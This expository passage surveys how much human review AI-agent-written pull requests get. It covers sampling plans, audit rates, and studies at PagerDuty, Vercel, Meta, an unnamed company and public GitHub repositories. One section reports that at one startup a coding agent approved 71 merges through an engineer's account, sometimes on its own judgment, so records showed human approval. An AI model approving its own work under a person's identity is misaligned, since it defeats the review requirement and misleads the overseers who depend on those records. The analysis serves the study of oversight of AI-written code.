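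Companies that let AI systems approve code often report zeros of this kind. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the software company Intercom, reports no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, which allows a revert rate of up to about 3%. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports no production incidents at Customer.io after 500 pull requests, which allows an incident rate of up to 0.6%. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report no reverts among 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review at Vercel, a web hosting company. They calculate their own upper limit of 0.6%, using a slightly more cautious formula than the rule of three.

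These limits apply to reverts and incidents, and a defect leads to either only if somebody notices it and thinks it serious enough. If one defect in five at Vercel would have led to a revert by the time of the count, the upper limit on the defect rate for the 671 pull requests would be about 2.2%. Nobody outside the company can say whether one in five is right, and the company could find out only by having people read some of those changes.

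### Tightening and relaxing inspection

Factories usually change their sampling plan as results come in. Under the military standard, a supplier starts on normal inspection and moves to tightened inspection if two of any five consecutive lots fail. In the example, tightened inspection uses a sample of 80 and keeps the acceptance number at 1. The supplier returns to normal inspection after five consecutive lots pass. If five lots fail during tightened inspection, acceptance stops until the supplier has corrected the cause.

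The standard allows smaller samples after ten lots in a row have passed, provided the samples contained few enough defective items and production is steady. This allowance ends if a lot fails or production becomes irregular. The current international standard, ISO 2859-1, uses a points score instead, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the threshold as 30. On plans with an acceptance number of 0 or 1, each pass adds two points and a failure resets the score, so a supplier needs 15 passes in a row.

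Switching between plans saves a lot of work. *Attribute Sampling Plans* calculates that moving between samples of 50 and 80 separates good suppliers from bad ones about as well as always taking 233. In lots of at most 280 items, a sample of 233 would be almost the whole lot. But the comparison is an average over a long series of lots. If an agent's work suddenly gets worse, the reviewer still checks the next batch under the normal plan, and its chances of passing are those in the table above.

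With weekly batches, an agent workflow would take ten to fifteen weeks to qualify for lighter review. Replacing the model during that time arguably interrupts the steady production that the rules require, so a cautious team would return to normal inspection whenever it changed models. The rules also work partly because rejected lots cost the supplier money. An agent loses nothing when a batch fails, so any pressure to improve has to fall on the people who maintain its instructions and tests.

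### Sampling some changes more than others

A simple random sample can miss the changes that matter most. In the running example, ten of the 100 pull requests are very long and contain 77.5% of the lines. A random sample of ten will include none of these long pull requests about one week in three. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the batch into groups and drawing at random from each. For example, a reviewer could draw nine of the 90 short pull requests and one of the ten long ones. The military standard describes a version of this in which the number drawn from each group is proportional to the group's size.

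Proportional sampling can select too few changes from small groups. *VeeReview* (2026) took its sample from 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. A proportional 10% sample would have contained only 46 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Even if reviewers found no defects in those 46, the upper limit on the defect rate would be 6.5% by the rule of three.

A team can instead read a larger share of a group it worries about, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes touch payments. Reviewers read 50 of those and find five defective, then read 45 of the other 900 and find one. The raw rate, 6 out of 95 or 6.3%, overstates the overall rate because payment changes are overrepresented in the sample. To correct for this, the team weights each defective change by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each defective payment change counts as 2 because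 reviewers read half of that group, and the defective change from the other group counts as 20 because they read a twentieth of it. The estimate is 5 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 30 defective changes, or 3%.

The estimate is uncertain because two-thirds of it comes from one defect. If the reviewer had missed that defect, the estimate would have been 1%. The team sampled payments heavily, so its results are good for payments but only rough for everything else.

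Reweighting can't help with changes that had no chance of selection. A team that uses a risk score to decide which changes people read needs to review some low-scoring changes at random, or it will never learn whether the score is right. Selection also has to be unpredictable, because an author who can tell which changes people will inspect can take more care over those, making the sample look better than the rest.

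### Measuring what reviewers miss

Several of these calculations depend on the yield, which a team can estimate for itself by planting defects. The team adds changes with known defects to the review queue without telling reviewers which ones they are, then counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the estimated yield is 60%. If the same reviewers find defects in 3% of ordinary changes, the true rate is probably about 5%.

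Twenty planted defects give only a rough estimate of the yield, since the 95% interval for 12 found out of 20 runs from about 39% to 78%. The planted defects also need to resemble the ones agents really make. If they are easier to spot, the team will overestimate its yield and underestimate how many real defects get past review. Somebody also has to make sure that no planted defect gets merged.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on an AI auditor, using a clean and a faulty version of each of 12 short programming tasks. After retries, the auditor found all 12 faults and accepted all 12 clean versions, but the 95% interval for the detection rate starts at 75.8%. The faults were also artificial, and the test did not include human reviewers.

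Reviewers also reject good code, and a team can measure how often by mixing in changes it already believes are good. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-generated pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written ones, so METR reports its results for AI models relative to that baseline.

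False alarms matter most when real defects are rare. If 1% of changes are defective and reviewers wrongly flag 2% of the sound ones, most of the changes they flag will be sound. A plan with an acceptance number of 1 rejects a batch at the second finding, so false alarms could fail many good batches. A second person should probably confirm each finding before it counts against the batch.

### PagerDuty's categories and the missing audit rate

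PagerDuty, which makes software for responding to outages, has designed a system in which agents earn permission to merge particular kinds of work. *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes ten work categories, ranging from low-risk work such as documentation and configuration changes to higher-risk work such as new features and database schema migrations. Each change also gets one of five impact tiers, based on how far it reaches and how hard it would be to undo. Each of the resulting 50 groups is closer to a uniform factory lot than a week of all the agents' changes would be.

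Language models sort the changes into groups. One classifier reads the ticket and the agent's plan before the work starts, and another reads the finished change. For each group, PagerDuty tracks the changeless approval rate, the share of agent-written pull requests that a human approved without asking for revisions. A group becomes eligible for auto-approval once it has enough examples and its rate is above a threshold, but PagerDuty doesn't give the threshold or the number of examples required.

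PagerDuty acknowledges that this rate doesn't show how carefully anyone read the changes. If reviewers ask for revisions only when they find a defect, and they find half of the defective changes, a changeless approval rate of 95% means that 10% of the changes were defective and half of those were approved without revision. Careless reviewing would raise the rate and help the agent qualify.

Splitting the changes into fifty groups also leaves little evidence about each one. If 3,000 agent-written changes were spread evenly, each group would have 60, and a group with no known defects could still have a defect rate of 5%. Real changes won't be spread evenly, so some groups would have far fewer. PagerDuty allows one rule to cover several groups, but combining their results would bring back the problem of mixed lots.

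Once a group starts merging automatically, it stops receiving the approvals that justified doing so. PagerDuty plans to track reverts, corrective changes, failed deployments, rollbacks and incidents instead, and to have people review a sample of the automatically merged changes. It also suggests returning a group to full human review from time to time to see whether its results hold up. If results were bad, engineering leaders would decide whether to withdraw an agent's permission, whereas factory inspection tightens automatically after failed lots. They could also withdraw permission for other reasons, such as a major launch. This discretion lets them respond to things a formula would miss, but it also lets them put off an unwelcome decision. As of July 2026 the system was not making merge decisions, so none of this had been tested in practice.

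PagerDuty doesn't say how large its sample will be, and no organisation appears to have published the rate at which people randomly audit its agent-written code. Intercom and Vercel describe monitoring what happens after a merge, but neither describes a random human audit. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a company where people review every AI-approved merge within a weekly cycle, covering "the full population (not a sample)". This removes the wait before merging but doesn't reduce the amount of code people have to read.

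Outsiders would learn little from the audit percentage alone. If a company audits 5% of its 200 merges a week, its reviewers read ten changes. Outsiders would need to know that number, how many defects the reviewers found, and how many they tend to miss.

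## A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. It later gave researchers access to its pull request history and its records of AI tool use. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues used this data to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They do not name the company, which took no part in the analysis.

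By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company also had more active developers, so its total volume was 3.1 times as high, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. About 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

Few companies would see output grow this fast. This company set no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He et al. therefore treat the gain in output as close to a best case. Reviewers at such a company also face more pressure than most.

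### How much of the growth came from AI

He et al. used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares each developer's output with their own earlier output and adjusts for how everyone else's output changed over the same period. Comparing output before and after June 2025 would mix the effect of AI with everything else that changed at the company. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would also mislead, because the early adopters were already opening more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using it.

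Suppose one developer starts using an AI tool in August and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while a colleague who doesn't use one goes from 20 to 22. The first developer's output rose by 50%, but 10% growth might have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the tool is about 36% (1.5 divided by 1.1). The design is "staggered" because developers started in different months. A deadline or new model that affected the whole company in August can't explain why another developer's output jumped in October.

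The main analysis covered 451 developers who adopted an AI tool and 113 who never did. It assumes that, without AI, both groups' output would have changed in the same way. The adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports that assumption. But the flat output can't rule out that some developers changed their working habits in the same month they took up AI.

The estimated gain depends on the method. The simplest method gives an average of 42%, and comparing developers only with colleagues in the same month lowers it to about 22%. Two stricter methods, which exclude people who have already adopted AI from the comparison group, give 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that an average understates the gain because it grows as developers use the tools more. Their preferred estimate, which includes this growth, is 46% at April 2026 levels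 of use, though they are more confident in its direction than its exact size.

This design provides much more evidence about output than about review. The company-wide review figures form a single monthly series, so He and colleagues describe how the figures changed without estimating how much of the change AI adoption caused.

They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that pull requests had grown larger. The median pull request went from 35 changed lines to 61, and the lines changed per developer each month rose about 2.4 times. The amount of code for reviewers to read therefore grew even faster than the number of pull requests.

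### More commented reviews, but a smaller share

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%, and it passed the human share shortly after the mandate.

He and colleagues also separated human reviews that included a written comment from silent approvals, as a rough measure of review depth. The share of pull requests with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%.

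These shares don't show how the counts changed, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Applying the percentages to those totals gives the following rough counts.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
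| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

The growth figures are approximate because the published percentages are approximate and may not all start from the same months. Silent approvals in the table are human coverage minus commented reviews, which comes to 47% in April 2026.

Reviewers were therefore commenting on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, even though the share with comments nearly halved. Most of that increase probably came from more reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled.

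Reviewers were commenting on more code than before, even though the share of reviews with comments fell, so the falling share alone doesn't show that they had given up on careful review. If their comments were as useful as ever, they were probably catching more defects in total. The larger number of commented reviews also gives the company more evidence about the mistakes its agents make, although reviewers didn't choose those changes at random.

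The falling share matters to anyone who depends on a particular change, because a human was much less likely to have examined and commented on it. The number of pull requests without a commented human review also rose about fourfold, from 61 to 245 on the table's figures. A company can hire more reviewers and get more written feedback from them, and still end up with far more code that they barely looked at.

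The share of silent approvals held steady, but the reviews themselves may have changed. Some changes that would once have received comments may now be approved silently, while others that would once have been approved silently may get no human review at all. The share would then stay the same even as reviewers read everything less closely. An AI reviewer may also have already pointed out the problems, leaving the human with nothing to add. The records don't distinguish that from the habit described in *The Pulse*, where developers approve whatever the AI reviewer has no comments on.

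The average number of human comments per pull request rose after the mandate, even though a smaller share of pull requests received a commented review. Reviewers may have concentrated their comments on fewer changes, though the count might also include authors' replies.

After the mandate, AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, so people hadn't stopped reviewing only the agents' work. But by the end, only about one in ten pull requests lacked the label, and those may have been unusual in other ways.

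### Automatic approval and the slow queue

Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and auto-approval. Changes then merged sooner, but the supplement to He and colleagues' paper shows that careful human review remained slow.

They measured the time from a developer's first recorded work on a change until someone merged or closed it. For merged pull requests, the 90th percentile (the time within which nine out of ten were finished) rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a commented human review, it was about 63 hours before volume rose sharply, peaked at about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

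The overall time improved because fewer changes were waiting for a careful review. The share of merged pull requests with a commented human review fell from a peak of about 48% before the mandate to about 21%. A manager who tracked only the overall time would have concluded that review was no longer a bottleneck, without seeing that most changes were skipping careful review.

The 73 hours don't prove that reviewers had become slower. If the company auto-approved its simplest changes, the ones left for people would be harder on average and take longer to review, even if reviewers worked as fast as before. Meta, whose reviewers came under similar pressure, used predicted risk to choose which changes to auto-approve, but He and colleagues don't say how this company chose. They also don't report a separate revert rate for auto-approved changes, which would have given some idea of whether it chose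 well.

AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of review. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with AI-labelled pull requests. This evidence is thin, because the extra time could be mostly waiting. The 20% figure could also be an underestimate, since auto-approval removed the human wait from many pull requests late in the period.

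### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

He and colleagues found that developers didn't undo or repair more of their changes relative to the volume of work. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. Reverts and repairs should have become more common if thinner review had let many more serious defects through.

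They put little weight on the merge rate, which declined from 91% to 85%. Once a company makes approval easier, a high merge rate may only mean its reviewers are rejecting less. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after approval, but they miss defects that nobody has noticed or traced to a particular change. A slow leak of customer data might go unnoticed for months, and code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted.

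Agents may also make reverts less common without making the code any better. When an agent can write a repair in minutes, a developer has less reason to undo the whole change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. This could mean that developers are repairing changes they would once have reverted, or that they are fixing old bugs they had put off. He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old or new bugs. They also identified fixes mainly from pull request titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

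The same growth figures show how the revert rate can fall while the number of reverts rises. Suppose a developer used to open 100 pull requests over some period, two of which were reverts. With 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts, the developer now opens 180, of which 2.8 on average are reverts. The revert rate has fallen from 2% to about 1.6%, but 40% more changes went wrong badly enough to undo. The rate better measures the reliability of a typical change, but customers are affected by the number of failures.

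Delay dilutes the revert rate further, because a revert in April may undo something merged in March, when there were fewer pull requests. If volume grows by 10% a month and reverts come a month late, dividing April's reverts by April's pull requests gives a rate about 9% too low. The effect is negligible for reverts that come within a day or two.

After the mandate, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts than unlabelled ones. This difference has little to do with quality, because the label on a revert shows who made the correction, not who wrote the faulty change. If a person reverts an agent's faulty change by hand, the revert counts as an unlabelled pull request and makes the AI-labelled group look better.

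He and colleagues therefore ran a separate test of follow-up fixes. For each pull request merged after the mandate, they checked whether its author opened a bug-fix pull request in the same repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes. But authors also opened new-feature pull requests more often after these changes, which suggests that they were simply busier. The estimated difference between the two increases was 0.3 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Extending the window to 14 days changed the results little.

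The test could easily have missed a real problem. About 45% of pull requests had a follow-up fix within a week, mostly because these developers open so many pull requests, and He and colleagues had no file-level data to show whether a fix was to the same code. They also counted only fixes by the pull request's author. A 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from roughly −1.8 to +2.4 percentage points. AI-labelled changes could have led to an extra fix in about one of every 40 pull requests without the test detecting it.

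The follow-up test also compares AI-labelled changes with other changes, although both went through the same thinner review. If less human attention let more defects through in both groups, the difference between them might not change. To measure the effect of the lost review, the company would have to compare similar changes that did and did not get a careful human reading, ideally with those readings assigned at random.

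Even if the thinner review let more defects through, the revert rate might barely move. Suppose that every 100 pull requests contain 10 defects, spread evenly, and that reviewers catch half of the defects in the pull requests they comment on and none in the rest. When they comment on 39% of pull requests, they catch about two defects and miss eight. At 21%, they catch about one and miss nine. Missed defects per pull request rise by only about 11%, which would be hard to see in a monthly revert rate. But with 3.1 times as many pull requests, the total number of missed defects would be about 3.4 times as high.

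That calculation assumes the automated reviewers caught nothing. By the end they were reviewing 84% of pull requests, and they may have caught more than the human reviewers had before. He et al. didn't measure what the automated reviewers found, so the flat revert rate is consistent with both possibilities.

He and colleagues concede most of these limits. They note that the company may apply its AI label to safer changes, that rising volume dilutes the revert share, and that both measures miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability. They conclude that their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out some loss of quality. They warn that such losses could build up unobserved as people examine less of the code. They advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, decide in advance which changes can skip human approval, and track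 the code that people no longer review.

### Coding activity and releases

He and colleagues had no release records either, so they couldn't say how much of the extra code reached customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that coding activity had risen far more than releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption may have been using AI privately.

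In the May 2026 version of the paper, adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised the number of commits (recorded batches of code changes) by a combined 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. The gap between commits and releases may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the release figure seems to include little or nothing from autonomous agents. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and interactive agents raised them by 20%, which already compounds to about 32%. Without autonomous agents, the increase in commits was about 140%.

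Demirer and colleagues think later human work, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases, limits output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. A value below 1 means the two are mainly complements, so extra code adds little unless people also do more work at the next stage. They infer this from how the gains shrink from one stage to the next and did not directly measure how long people spent on review.

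A stable defect rate per pull request might not reassure customers. Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, so the average release would contain about 38% more pull requests and, at the same defect rate, about 38% more defective ones. This estimate is rough because many GitHub projects never publish formal releases, and they could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

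A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton looked at the review stage more directly, using records from more than 700 companies. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), companies produced 23% more pull requests after adopting coding agents, but the rate at which they completed whole features showed no statistically significant change. Comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of pull requests that human reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

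Most of these companies had moved far less of their review to machines. By March 2026, 80% of them used some form of AI review, but Infobae reports that AI agents took part in only 10.8% of pull requests, compared with about 84% at the company studied by He and colleagues. The companies relied more on people, and the share of their employees who reviewed code rose by 14%.

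## Public GitHub repositories: which agent pull requests a human looked at

Anyone can download the history of a public GitHub repository, so researchers can count reviews across thousands of projects instead of depending on one company's records. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma and colleagues found that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, and only 16% had a review from a human. In the repositories that allowed a direct comparison, pull requests written by people were hardly more likely to get a human review, so these figures don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular.

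### Agents and people in the same repositories

The pull requests come from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues crawled from GitHub in 2025. It contains more than 932,000 pull requests and covers five coding agents. Duma and colleagues kept the repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity, which left 33,596 agent pull requests. The VeeReview sample described earlier came from a set of the same size. That set had only about 460 pull requests from Claude Code, so these results are weak evidence about that agent.

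A pull request counted as reviewed if it had at least one review comment. The table shows the results as shares of all pull requests in each group.

| Recorded review | Agent pull requests, all repositories | Agent pull requests, repositories with both | Human pull requests, repositories with both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| AI and human | 12% | 24% | 14% |
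| Human only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Any human review | 16% | 30% | 31% |
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

Of the agent pull requests, 61% had no review from a human or an AI system, and AI systems alone reviewed another 23%, so 84% had no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) incorrectly cites 61% as the share without human review.

The last two columns cover repositories where the dataset has pull requests by both agents and people. People reviewed 2,896 of the 9,616 agent pull requests there (30.1%) and 1,718 of the 5,574 human ones (30.8%). Of the 23,980 agent pull requests in other repositories, only about 10% had any human review. The low overall review rate therefore seems to depend more on where people use agents than on whether a project's reviewers treat agent and human pull requests differently.

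The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and agents probably wrote some of the pull requests counted as human. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 mislabelled ones, but agents don't always leave a trace. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports 27,842 infrastructure-code pull requests from "silent" agents and 10,779 from disclosed agents.

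Agent and human pull requests differed more in the kinds of comments people left than in the share that people reviewed. The researchers sorted human comments using keyword rules. A comment that names an agent and gives it a command, such as telling it to fix a failing check, counts as steering. Commands to test servers and other bots count as automation, and every other human comment counts as human review. The rules correctly sorted 96.5% of 800 comments checked by hand. Steering made up 26% of human comments on agent pull requests and under 2% of those on human pull requests.

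People also commented less on agents' work. In the repositories with both human and agent authors, they left about 43 human-review comments per 100 agent pull requests, compared with 74 per 100 human ones. Part of this gap may come from how comments were counted, because replies such as "done" count as human-review comments when a human author writes them but as AI comments when an agent does.

The categories don't cleanly separate people who read the code from people who didn't. A reviewer who finds a bug and tells Copilot to fix it has inspected the code, but the comment may count as steering under the rules. Someone who only writes "lgtm", short for "looks good to me", counts as a human reviewer. The researchers tried to separate such remarks from comments about the code, but gave up because annotators often disagreed.

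### Who reviewed the merged changes

Human review of agents' pull requests appears to have become more common since AIDev's data was collected. Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,000 repositories that had at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and people, and retrieved the histories of 2,860 of them up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's merged pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

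Those rates pool all merged pull requests, so projects with more of them count for more. When each project counts equally, an average of 34.5% of merged agent pull requests had no human review over the whole period, compared with 30.5% of those by people. In the median project the share was close to zero every month, so unreviewed merges were concentrated in a minority of projects. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Some projects may have become more careful, but the share would also fall if careful projects started using agents later.

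Projects that skipped review seem to have done so selectively, depending on the type of change. Among projects that merged changes without review, no human reviewed 69% of agent pull requests for tests, 41% of those for refactors (changes to the structure of code that shouldn't alter its behaviour) and 25% of those for bug fixes. For pull requests written by humans, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change.

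Coverage looks much higher here than in AIDev partly because Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged pull requests. They also counted a pull request as reviewed if its author was the only person in the discussion. For an agent's pull request, they treated the developer who launched the agent as the author. The table gives the average across projects.

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
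|---|---:|---:|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the author reviewed about 25% of agent pull requests and 48% of human ones (the sum of the last two rows). Counting the developer who launched the agent as an independent reviewer would raise the agent share to about 66%. That developer may spot coding mistakes that the agent missed, but if they misunderstood the task when they wrote the instructions, they will probably approve code that repeats the misunderstanding.

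People often merge their own pull requests too. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the account that submitted a pull request also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent cases and 57.6% of human ones. In the five repositories studied in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a third party approved 35% of agent pull requests, almost all from an agent called Devin, and 53% of human ones. Among the pull requests without such approval, 61% of the human ones were merged, usually by their author, compared with 12% of the agent ones.

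The most recent count, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), covers only 230 agent pull requests, merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026 in public repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author. If the 230 were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 38% to 51%. This doesn't contradict the 12% from February, because this count excludes the author's own review.

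Amplifying reports human review for 87.5% of pull requests from Cursor and 33.3% of those from Claude Code, but its sample has only 230 pull requests across six agents, so each percentage is based on few of them. The difference may also depend on whose account the agent uses. A developer's review is left out when the agent works through the developer's account, because the developer is then the author, but it can count as independent review when the agent has its own account.

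### What a review record leaves out

Someone may read a pull request carefully without commenting on it. In the AIDev counts, pull requests approved without comment count as unreviewed, because there was no way to tell whether anyone had read them. At the company that doubled its pull requests, this rule would have lowered human review coverage in April 2026 from 68% to about 21%.

Developers can also read the code before it reaches GitHub. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually inspected 364 merged agent pull requests and found that 79.1% had no visible rounds of feedback and no corrections committed by a reviewer. Feedback or corrections appeared in 29 of the 49 from Copilot but only 1 of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Developers may have asked Codex for corrections before opening the pull request, in which case GitHub would show only the finished version. This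 seems more plausible than that they cared so much less about what Codex wrote.

Some unreviewed pull requests are never merged. The 61% figure isn't limited to merged pull requests, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites work by Hindi and colleagues in which most rejected agent pull requests closed without any comment on the code. A maintainer who closes a pull request unread may lose a useful contribution but adds no unread code to the program. An estimate of the risk from unread code should therefore count only merged changes.

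A pull request can also have a recorded approval even though no human read it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company required approval from someone other than the author, and from 3 October 2026 all 263 merges into its main branch, excluding automatic dependency updates, met this requirement. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji.

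Manji discovered this by matching GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, which outside researchers would not have. Even with the transcripts, Manji couldn't tell how many of the 71 changes a person had read. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision and sometimes it had decided for itself, and nobody recorded which. The 27% comes from one private company with three engineers, so it can't be applied to public repositories, but the same problem can occur there wherever agents use people's accounts.

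Human reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for human pull requests in the same repositories fell over that period. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found that approvals rose with experience, but it did not find the predicted decline in the language of comments.

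Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between this finding and their own evidence of growing oversight. Both can be true, because the evidence of oversight concerns how many pull requests get reviewed, while this finding concerns how individuals review them. The reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and given it more of those, rather than become careless. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, but a change of the same size can be easier to check.

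Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. The rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts. People may be writing as many comments as before, but each line gets less recorded attention.

Some comments show that a reviewer knew more of the project than the changed lines. Farrag examined 92,042 human comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 repositories and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have used. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. Farrag found no robust difference between agent and human pull requests.

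Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test understanding directly by asking the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without an AI's help. If they couldn't adequately explain a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If the failure rate were 5%, it would take 90 audits for the same chance. The proposal still needs a pilot. A good explanation would show that somebody understood the work, though they could have done so without reading every line.

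### Which contributions get a maintainer's time

Maintainers of public projects also receive pull requests from strangers and have to decide which ones to read. In the survey of 239 practitioners described earlier (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*), only 19.2% said they applied the same entry criteria regardless of who or what wrote the code. Before starting to review an AI-written pull request, 66.5% wanted it to pass the automated tests, 56.9% wanted a clear description and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

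The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, chosen by 64.9% of respondents. About half chose very large, undivided pull requests, and about half chose behaviour changes without tests. Few respondents rejected AI-written code outright. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would not stay to maintain it, 55.6% would ask the person to show that they understood the change, while 12.6% would close a pull request that looked like unedited AI output.

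The type of change also mattered. Respondents rated how willing they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests. For documentation, 85.4% were likely to accept a human's change and 66.9% an AI's. The largest difference was for refactors, at 52.3% for a human's change and 19.7% for an AI's. Few would accept either for security-sensitive code. Rahman and colleagues treat these differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship, because the AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently.

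The survey answers about refactors fit poorly with what some projects did. In the repositories that merged changes without review, 41% of agents' refactors had no human reviewer. The survey respondents may be more cautious than the developers on those projects. They may also have been thinking of a stranger's contribution, while in many of the unreviewed merges, developers could have been accepting work from agents they had launched.

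Some projects have turned these preferences into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. Survey respondents also suggested limiting how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open, and sending login or permission changes to the person responsible for that code.

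This triage saves reading time, but because the selection isn't random, the defects maintainers find are weak evidence about the pull requests they skipped. An agent can also write a clear description and plausible tests for faulty code. Respondents gave more weight to behaviour that is harder to automate: 82.4% said a professional response to initial feedback strongly influenced whether they trusted a newcomer's AI-written pull request, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. But a maintainer has to spend time giving feedback before seeing how the newcomer responds.

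## Meta and Vercel: sending only the riskier changes to people

Open-source maintainers decide for themselves which agent-written pull requests are worth their time. At Meta and Vercel, software now makes much of that decision by estimating how risky each change is. Changes that look safe enough can merge without human approval, which leaves people more time for the rest. Both companies report very few failures among the changes that skipped human review. But the software had rated those changes low-risk, so they would probably have failed less often than the others even if people had read every one.

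Both companies are also reporting on themselves. Meta has not released the data behind its results, and Vercel ran its trial partly on AI products it sells.

### The Diff Risk Score

Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a pull request, which Meta calls a diff, is to cause a production incident, a fault serious enough to affect users. One early use was in code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping week when some teams stopped merging code for fear of breaking something. With the score, they could merge low-risk diffs during a freeze. During one sensitive period in 2024, according to Meta (2025), engineers merged more than 10,000 diffs that a freeze would previously have blocked.

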